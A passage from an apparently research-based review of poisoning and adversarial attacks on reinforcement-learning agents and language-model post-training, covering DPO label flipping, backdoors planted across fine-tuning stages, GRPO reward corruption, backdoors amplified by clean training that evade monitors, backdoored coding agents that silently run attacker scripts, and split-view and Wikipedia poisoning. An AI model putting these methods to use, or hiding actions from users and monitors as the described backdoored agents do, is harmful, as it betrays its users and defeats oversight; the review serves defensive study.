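The defended policies lost at most about one point of clean success. But Ahmed trained and tested them on the same kinds of attack, whereas Fan and colleagues tested on a new one. The tests may also miss the worst case. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to a one-step attack with $\epsilon = 0.20$, yet a ten-step attack with the same limit and five restarts left the undefended team at 72.5%. Ten steps should normally do at least as much harm as one, so the ten-step attack was probably weak.

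The strength of the attacks used in training matters too. If they are too weak, the agent learns little, and if they are too strong, it may never earn a reward to learn from. Schott and colleagues adjust the strength to the situation. Their reward-preserving attacks must leave

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

within reach of an agent that has adapted to the attack. If a state is worth 10 normally and 0 under the worst attack, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 requires the attacker to leave at least 6 attainable. The attacker may then distort observations heavily on open ground but only slightly on the bridge. In practice, a second network estimates these values from experience, so the guarantee is only approximate.

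They retrained a HalfCheetah agent in this way for 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the reward-preserving agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more both under attack and without one. It still performed well without an attack, though agents trained at a fixed strength slightly outperformed it at some attack strengths. The experiment covered one simulated task, with three training runs per setting.

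### Certified lower bounds

A test measures performance only against the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate gives a return that no attacker within the budget can push the agent below. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, obtain one by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. An attacker who shifts an observation by $\epsilon$ only shifts the distribution from which the noisy observation comes. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most

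$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and the agent averages 90 with the noise. If $\epsilon$ is half of $\sigma$, the distance is 0.20, so the average can't fall below about 70. If $\epsilon$ is twice $\sigma$, the distance is 0.68 and the guarantee drops to about 22. Li and colleagues use a more refined calculation and extend it to a risk-averse score that penalises variable returns.

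The budget here covers the whole episode, unlike the per-step limits in the attacks above. Under the usual Euclidean measure, a change of $0.1\sigma$ at each step adds up to $\sigma$ over 100 steps and $3.2\sigma$ over 1,000 steps, and the latter leaves almost no guarantee. The derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an early error has lasting effects, and cite earlier work showing that an attacker's total budget can be moved to the first step in a similar setting.

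The experiments computed bounds for Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Training the agent to avoid risk generally raised the certified return, but too much caution lowered it again. In the maintenance problem, a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5. A cautious agent repairs early, so a misread wear level is less likely to change its decision, but an over-cautious agent repairs too often.

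The certificate covers only the policy with added noise. When Ahmed added such noise to the path-finding policies, success without any attack dropped to about 65%. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the policy without noise, and so without the certificate.

### Agents that plan with a learned world model

Some robots use a world model, a network that predicts future observations, to compare possible actions before moving. The data-poisoning attack mentioned earlier corrupts the training of such a model. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, left the model intact and altered only the current camera image, which made the model predict a false future. They measured the damage as one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions from the true and altered images.

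Their detector uses the world model's ability to remove noise from a prediction, since a corrupted future needs more correction than a natural-looking one. Its AUROC was 0.89 at the smallest budget tested and 1.00 at larger ones. They then let the attacker accept less damage in exchange for a lower detection score.

| Weight the attacker gives to evasion | Damage to the prediction | Detector's AUC |
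|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the damage, which fell from 0.279 to 0.064. But at a damage of 0.156, more than half the original, altered predictions already looked less suspicious than genuine ones. It is unknown whether that much damage would make a robot fail.

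In a simulated manipulation task, a planner that predicted the outcomes of four candidate actions and chose the best succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. It succeeded only once under tiny adversarial perturbations ($\epsilon = 0.01$), compared with 14 times under random noise of the same size. Another robot policy, which reacts to each new observation and doesn't depend on accurate predictions, was tested under a much larger perturbation, and its success rate fell only from 97.8% to 96.6%.

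A further test suggests that the failures came mainly from the step that carried out the action, rather than from the planning. At $\epsilon = 0.06$, the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when only the step that ranked the candidates received the altered image. It never succeeded when only the step that carried out the action received it. That step uses the image both directly and to refine the action with the world model, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these two uses.

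### From altered pixels to real sensors

Nearly all of these attackers directly alter the numbers the policy receives. A physical attacker would have to produce the same changes through a lens and a sensor, which is impossible for some of them. The 0.001 perturbations on Atari are about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding would erase them. On the indoor track, nobody showed that an object in front of the camera could produce the altered encoded numbers. The SHIFT attacker has to replace whole frames in real time, and a laser scanner might still detect the missing pedestrian.

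Malware in the perception software could give an attacker this access, and Fan and colleagues assume such a compromise. But an attacker with that much control might also be able to send false commands to the motors. An attacker without this access has to change the scene itself, with an object that keeps working as the distance, angle and light change. That was difficult even in the backdoor experiments, where the robot had been trained to respond to the floor patch. An opponent's odd but legal movements avoid this problem because they are real events that any working camera would record. Gleave demonstrated such movements only in simulation, against victims that received the opponent's position directly, so how well they would work through a real camera is also untested.

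## Experiments that corrupt feedback in language-model post-training

A language model also learns as an agent during post-training. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, its action is the next token, and it usually receives a reward when the answer is complete. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with training on feedback about which answers are good.

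Some feedback comes from people, who choose between pairs of answers. Other feedback comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running code against tests. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### What a flipped preference does

Developers use comparisons in two main ways. They can train a reward model to give preferred answers higher scores, then use PPO to raise the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Flipped labels teach the reward model false scores, which it then passes on to the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Its loss for one comparison is

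$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The margin $m$ measures how much more the preferred answer's probability has risen during training than the rejected answer's, and a larger margin gives a lower loss.

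Flipping the label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, which turns $m$ into $-m$. Training then makes the original margin negative instead of positive, so the model learns to favour the worse answer.

If many comparisons present the same choice and an attacker flips a share $p$ of them, the loss is lowest when the margin is $m = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$. This margin is 2.2 with 10% flipped, 0.85 with 30% and 0 with half, and it changes sign only when more than half are flipped. A few flips therefore weaken a common preference without reversing it. However, an attacker may control all the comparisons that contain a rare trigger, and could then reverse the preference in those cases.

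### Choosing which labels to flip

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studied an attacker who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but can't add comparisons. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the reward margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)-1$ for a correct label and $\sigma(m)$ for a flipped one. Flipping a label therefore raises the derivative by 1, however far training has progressed.

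This makes the attack easy to analyse for a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features $\psi(x,y)$, up to a constant for each prompt. Each flip then shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, $\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$, where $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers. To make the learner settle on chosen parameters, the attacker calculates the gradient $g$ of the clean loss at those parameters and looks for flips that cancel it:

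$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta\,\Delta\psi_i = -g, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad |F| \ge \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

The bound on the number of flips, $|F|$, holds because no feature vector is longer than 1. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target, $g$ generally grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and so does the number of flips needed. The attacker must therefore control a share of the labels, whereas a nearly constant number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining text.

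The total shift also depends on the directions of the individual shifts. A hundred shifts of length 1 add up to a shift of length 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are at right angles to each other. A dataset of varied comparisons is therefore harder to redirect.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested two methods of searching for labels to flip on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They made the target policy by flipping seven of the labels, so they knew that a solution existed. Both methods found those seven flips, and the resulting policy was at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. The test shows that the search works on a small log-linear model, but it does not show that seven flips could give a large language model a harmful policy of the attacker's choice.

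### A defence that ignores the most influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) bases a defence on the same property. The length of the shift, $\beta\lVert\Delta\psi_i\rVert$, is the same whether or not somebody has flipped the label. The defender can therefore rank the comparisons by how much harm a flip could do, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K removes the $K$ highest-ranked comparisons, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

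The training data contained 160,000 comparisons, and the attacker flipped 30% of them. The table shows the KL divergence between each final policy and one trained on clean labels. In the targeted attack, all three methods also had a penalty for moving far from the starting parameters.

| Attack | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the most influential comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
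| Aims for a chosen policy | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Trim-K removed 88% of the damage from the first attack, but that attack flips the kind of comparison that Trim-K discards. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K improved on the penalty alone by only 9%.

The theory also suggests that trimming can make an attack more damaging. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by up to $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\delta$ is the largest remaining shift. If every flip were equally harmful and $K$ were 30% of $N$, this would be $0.43\delta$, compared with $0.30\delta$ for ordinary DPO. If trimming removes only honest comparisons, the flips make up a larger share of those that remain. Trimming helps only if some comparisons are much more influential than others.

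The defender must also choose $K$ well, since too low a value invalidates the guarantee and too high a value discards useful data. Against smaller attacks, trimming and the penalty could do more harm than the flips. The experiments used log-linear models with features from a fixed sentence encoder, apart from preliminary tests on small nonlinear policies.

### Poisoning several stages

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested preference poisoning on language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker wanted a model that normally refuses harmful requests but complies when a trigger phrase is present. The researchers poisoned some of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data, flipped the labels of some comparisons, or did both with the same trigger.

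Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) gave an attack success rate above 90% after fine-tuning alone. Clean training with either DPO or PPO then reduced the rate to nearly zero. A similar attack by Zhang, Rando and colleagues on pretraining data had no measurable effect after clean post-training.

But the backdoor had not disappeared completely. Flipping a small share of the preference labels brought it back, as these results for the smallest model show.

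| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of DPO comparisons flipped | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing one stage at a time makes each attack look negligible. This fits the fine-tuning attack, but flipping 1.5% of the comparisons was highly effective by itself. They also add the 0.5% and 1% in the fourth row to get a total budget of 1.5%, although these are shares of two different datasets.

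The conclusion fits PPO better. Flipping 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect on its own, but it worked in the larger models after 2% of the refusals had been poisoned. Even the combined attack failed on the smallest model. In a three-stage test, clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it.

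When two attackers used different triggers, each trigger worked mostly independently of the other. The phrase from the DPO stage lowered the average safety score of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 1.14 to −5.23, while the phrase from fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.44. With PPO, neither phrase had much effect. The stronger results therefore depend on one attacker having access to both datasets, or on two attackers agreeing on a trigger.

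### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is now a standard algorithm for training with automatic checks. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm calculates an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. If the checker wrongly accepts the second answer, both become 0.5.

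| Answer | Advantage with correct checking | Advantage after one false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Second (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Third and fourth (wrong) | −0.58 | −1.00 |

Training now reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one, and the right answer gets less credit than it should. If the checker instead falsely rejects the only correct answer, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If all four answers are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73.

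### Is GRPO robust to poisoning?

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it "essentially robust" to preference poisoning. That protection comes from using an automatic check, which leaves no outside preference labels for an attacker to flip. GRPO can also use a learned reward model, and flipped labels could then corrupt its rewards as they do with PPO.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes an earlier attack on decentralised training, in which participants generate answers separately, share them, and each train on the whole collection. A dishonest participant can submit an answer that passes the check but contains unwanted material in its reasoning. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so a correct answer with an advantage of +1.73 reinforces the unwanted material as much as the useful steps.

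In the main tests, one of four participants was dishonest and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The first of the two defences tested relies on all participants holding the same model, and rejects an answer if any token is outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The second uses a larger language model to judge each answer and gives no reward to those flagged as malicious.

| What the attacker taught honest models | Effect without a defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
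|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To write that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | It worked until about step 50, then faded |
| To import an attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

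The likelihood check misses the false sum because "5" is already a plausible next token under the model. It can't detect the long answers either, since the attacker gets them from the shared model.

The judge also rejects some honest answers. In a separate test, a judge with 14 billion parameters, instructed to reason before deciding, accepted 1.5% of answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of answers with the irrelevant phrase, but only 75% of honest answers. Without the reasoning, it accepted 95% of honest answers and 86% of answers with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit to counter the remaining attack. They did not test answers written specifically to deceive the judge.

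Sanderson and colleagues answer that this attack falls outside their threat model, which assumes central training on trusted computers, so the two papers agree on the facts. GRPO with an automatic check leaves no preference labels to attack, but the developer still has to trust whoever supplies the answers, the prompts, the answer key and the starting model. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that poisoning less than 2% of the training data can plant a backdoor even when the reward checker is untouched.

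### When the checker makes mistakes

Automatic checks also produce false rewards without an attacker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Software tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, and language-model judges also tend to accept too many answers.

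Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answer says. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is then

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If 10% of wrong answers are accepted and 20% of right answers are rejected, the average reward is 0.8 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, so the difference, $J$, is 0.7. Learning should be slower but still favour right answers. If half of all rewards are flipped, $J$ is 0 and the reward contains no information about correctness. If more than half are flipped, training favours wrong answers.

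Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4, so the formula omits some property of the model that affects the outcome.

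Errors that the model can trigger are far more dangerous. In another study from the survey, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. In a separate study, a language-model judge accepted stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

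An attacker who can tamper with a checker would therefore probably do more harm by creating one dependable loophole than by adding many random errors. Consistent false rewards also did more harm than random ones in the attacks on simulated robots.

Fixing a known loophole helps but may leave others. In one experiment in the survey, researchers retrained a judge on strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused, but a new search found strings that the retrained judge still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues had to replace the faulty checker with a correct one every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

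### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong answer key can also corrupt feedback, even when the checker works perfectly. Several studies had suggested that this does little harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset whose answers earlier researchers had described as all wrong, and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the software had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

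Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers from the answer key and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the wrong ones that remained. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with a clean key, and about the same as when they rewarded it only for putting an answer in the required box. When 10% of the key was wrong, average accuracy across several benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. When half the key was wrong, five proposed improvements to GRPO, some designed to correct for noise, did about as well as the basic algorithm.

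Ordinary human error caused similar damage. In a sample of 600 examples that translate questions into database queries, 62% needed correction. Models trained on the original sample scored 5% to 12% lower than those trained on the corrected one.

The harm from a false label depends partly on whether the model would ever give that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls the label active if the model would and inactive if it wouldn't. Suppose the false label is 17. If the model never answers 17, every answer gets a reward of 0 and training skips the question. If the model often answers 17 by mistake, training reinforces the mistake. Zhu and Kang took their false labels from the model's own mistakes, so many were probably active.

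Random numbers in the key did the most harm in Zhu and Kang's tests, lowering accuracy to 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's, even though they should mostly be inactive. GRPO's reward scaling may explain this. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16 answers, a single answer that happened to match the key would have an advantage of 3.9, so the few rewards the model received would strongly reinforce lucky guesses.

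### Random rewards that raise scores

Training a model on false rewards does not always lower its accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of false or weak reward and measured the change in its MATH-500 accuracy.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
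| The required format | 13.8 |

The figure for wrong answers may be too high, since Zhu and Kang found correct answers among those counted as wrong, but this doesn't affect the result for random rewards. Other model families, such as Llama, gained little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, clipping stops a token with a probability of 0.9 from falling below 0.72. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the token from rising. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and tokens the model already favours become more likely. For Qwen, these include tokens that begin a solution in code, which often leads it to the right answer. The Interconnects article *Reinforcement learning with random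 rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that when given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also finds that false rewards bring out memorised answers. On a newer benchmark the gain was marginal, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, so the model may only have learned to format its answers better.

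*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. It attributes them to the model's strength, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found problems with all of these explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which memorisation can't explain. They also trained two versions of the same OLMo model on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of main pretraining and the other from slightly later. When the answers were written by the earlier version, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When they were written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Answer quality was the same for both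 versions in each comparison, so something in the model being trained must also matter.

Mao and colleagues suggest that random rewards help a model use skills it already has, if the prompt points to them. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. These figures come from the best of many runs, and the average gains were much smaller.

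A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the reward is sound. The score is more informative when developers test several model families on problems newer than the models.

### Clean training that amplifies a backdoor

Reinforcement learning with an unaltered reward can strengthen a backdoor that a model already has. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send questions to an attacker's server. After fine-tuning, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time. After GRPO with clean data and an unaltered reward, the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on training prompts, and to between 13% and 30% on prompts from other datasets.

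The server led the model to use it more often by returning correct answers. If the model fails a hard question three times and gets it right once with the server's help, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73. Lai and colleagues found that answers using the server had higher advantages than other answers before the model began to use it more often. On Qwen, the rate of server use stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300, so a test before or early in this training would have found no server use.

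This seems to contradict the results of Sanderson and colleagues, whose backdoor nearly vanished under clean training. The results probably differ because complying with a harmful request goes against clean preference labels, whereas getting the right answer from a server satisfies a check for correctness. The backdoor in the command-line agents described earlier also survived clean post-training, perhaps because the attacker's command did not affect the reward.

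The attacker can also use the server to change how the model behaves later. In one test, the server added an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer to its answers, and Qwen learned to copy it. On 103 new questions about printers, the share of answers mentioning the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even when the model did not contact the server. In a similar test with insecure code, the share of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the advertisement and refused to copy it, but still sent its questions to the server.

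The attack failed when 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, a smaller share than in the successful runs. It also requires training prompts similar to the poisoned examples and an open internet connection during training.

Existing monitors did badly. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, and none of the 13 had used the server. Lai and colleagues also asked a language model to audit the answers, and one of its 22 alarms was correct. They expect a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use to notice the calls. Blocking unapproved connections during training should also stop this version of the attack, although they did not test that defence.

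## Poisoning attempts and weak points observed outside the laboratory

The researchers in the preceding experiments could put false data wherever they needed it, but an outside attacker first has to get it into someone else's training set. There is good evidence that outsiders could do this and that some have tried, but very little evidence that anyone has damaged a trained model this way.

### Buying part of an image dataset

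Large image-text datasets such as LAION-400M, which developers use to train CLIP-type encoders, list web addresses and captions but don't include the pictures, partly because republishing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user has to download the pictures separately. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and its later users receive different pictures.

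*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examines which domains hosting images for datasets such as LAION-400M had expired, and what the cheapest ones cost. By spending $60 on these domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Minimum share that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
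| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

To see whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only an error message, so nobody received a fake image.

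They tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys a domain can change its pictures but not their captions, so they looked for suitable captions among the pictures on domains that could have been bought for $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of those pictures. A CLIP-type model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, they made an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These results show that an attacker could use a real weakness to damage a model, but the attack was only simulated.

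To look for signs that somebody had already used the method, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains with both new owners and changed pictures. They found one in CC-3M, which belonged to a domain speculator and showed advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The LAION-400M search could easily have missed an attack, though. By August 2022, about 183 million of the dataset's pictures had changed, mostly for innocent reasons such as resizing, and the researchers examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

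### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Editors often remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A false sentence captured in a snapshot stays there even after an editor removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues called the method of exploiting this "frontrunning".

The attacker has to know when the copying program will reach an article. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so if it reached an article five hours into the last run, it will probably do so at about the same point in the next. The researchers estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the right time on average, and about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. After allowing for edits made too late or reverted too soon, they calculated that false text could enter 6.5%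 of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

The researchers calculated these figures from past edit records and changed nothing on Wikipedia. They expected limits on editing speed and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. However, a backdoor would need far less than 6.5% of the articles.

### What the keepers of datasets changed

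Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. Downloaders can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

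Checking hashes can remove much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only the matching images would discard about 62% of those still available, nearly all of them probably harmless. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared came without hashes. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already malicious when the dataset's maintainer first collected them.

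For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Neither remedy suits a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted first version and no editors to correct it.

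### Downloaded models and coding agents

Developers can also import a model that is already corrupted. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study that shares three authors with that article, measured such an attack.

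In that study, the attacker fine-tunes a freely available model and republishes it as an improved version. The poisoned training examples are records of coding sessions in which a trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as the result of a file search. The agent then adds the attacker's command to its ordinary actions. For example, it might download and run a script, then finish the user's task without mentioning the script. Matching records without the trigger train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

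This fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, which might have put users off. A short period of reinforcement learning on coding tasks then restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. In tests with two models and three coding tools, the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some of the backdoored models did better than the clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer comparing scores might choose them.

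Syros and colleagues found that the attack hardly worked unless the training examples included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might therefore detect the attack, although the user would see nothing unusual in the final reply.

The researchers built these backdoored models themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not that attackers have used them. The same is true of Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), in which editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in an agent. Advanced AI agents could detect the edits. The method needs no poisoned data, so clean training data doesn't guarantee that a downloaded model is safe.

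Criminals did attack the supply chain of agents that same month, but by a more ordinary method. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents contained code that stole login credentials as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" here refers to the software. No model was corrupted, and attackers who can steal credentials this way have little need for a backdoored model.

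### Activists who publish corrupted text

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly tries to corrupt AI training data. It gives website owners links to corrupted material that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the material is computer code with logical errors and other bugs. The organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people involved work for major US AI companies.

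Landymore reported no effect on any trained model, but the article appeared about a week after the project's launch, too early for an effect to show. The project's task is harder than planting a backdoor. Buggy code without a trigger could at most lower a model's general quality, and in the pretraining experiments that kind of damage depended on the share of bad text. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. All of them would have to get past the developer's filters.

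A larger public effort is the Reddit group r/poisonai, which AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Accounts of its purpose differ. According to Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026), the group aims to produce misinformation that AI models will take in uncritically. Schurter's *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (2026) describes its best-known action as sabotage meant to draw attention to AI's problems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider movement's goal as making future models less useful.

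Reddit has taken no action against the group. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the group's posts are clearly satire and so would not generally count as misleading under the site's rules.

### Why a false search answer doesn't show poisoned training

In June 2026, members of r/poisonai posted that President Trump had died of rabies on June 7, after a bite from Vice President Vance. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim. In August, AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed and regurgitated" it, wording that could suggest the model had learned the claim in training.

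A search summary system finds pages that match the question, puts their text into the model's prompt, and has the model summarize it. A false page can therefore make the summary false without any change to the model's weights. This is like tampering with what a trained agent observes.

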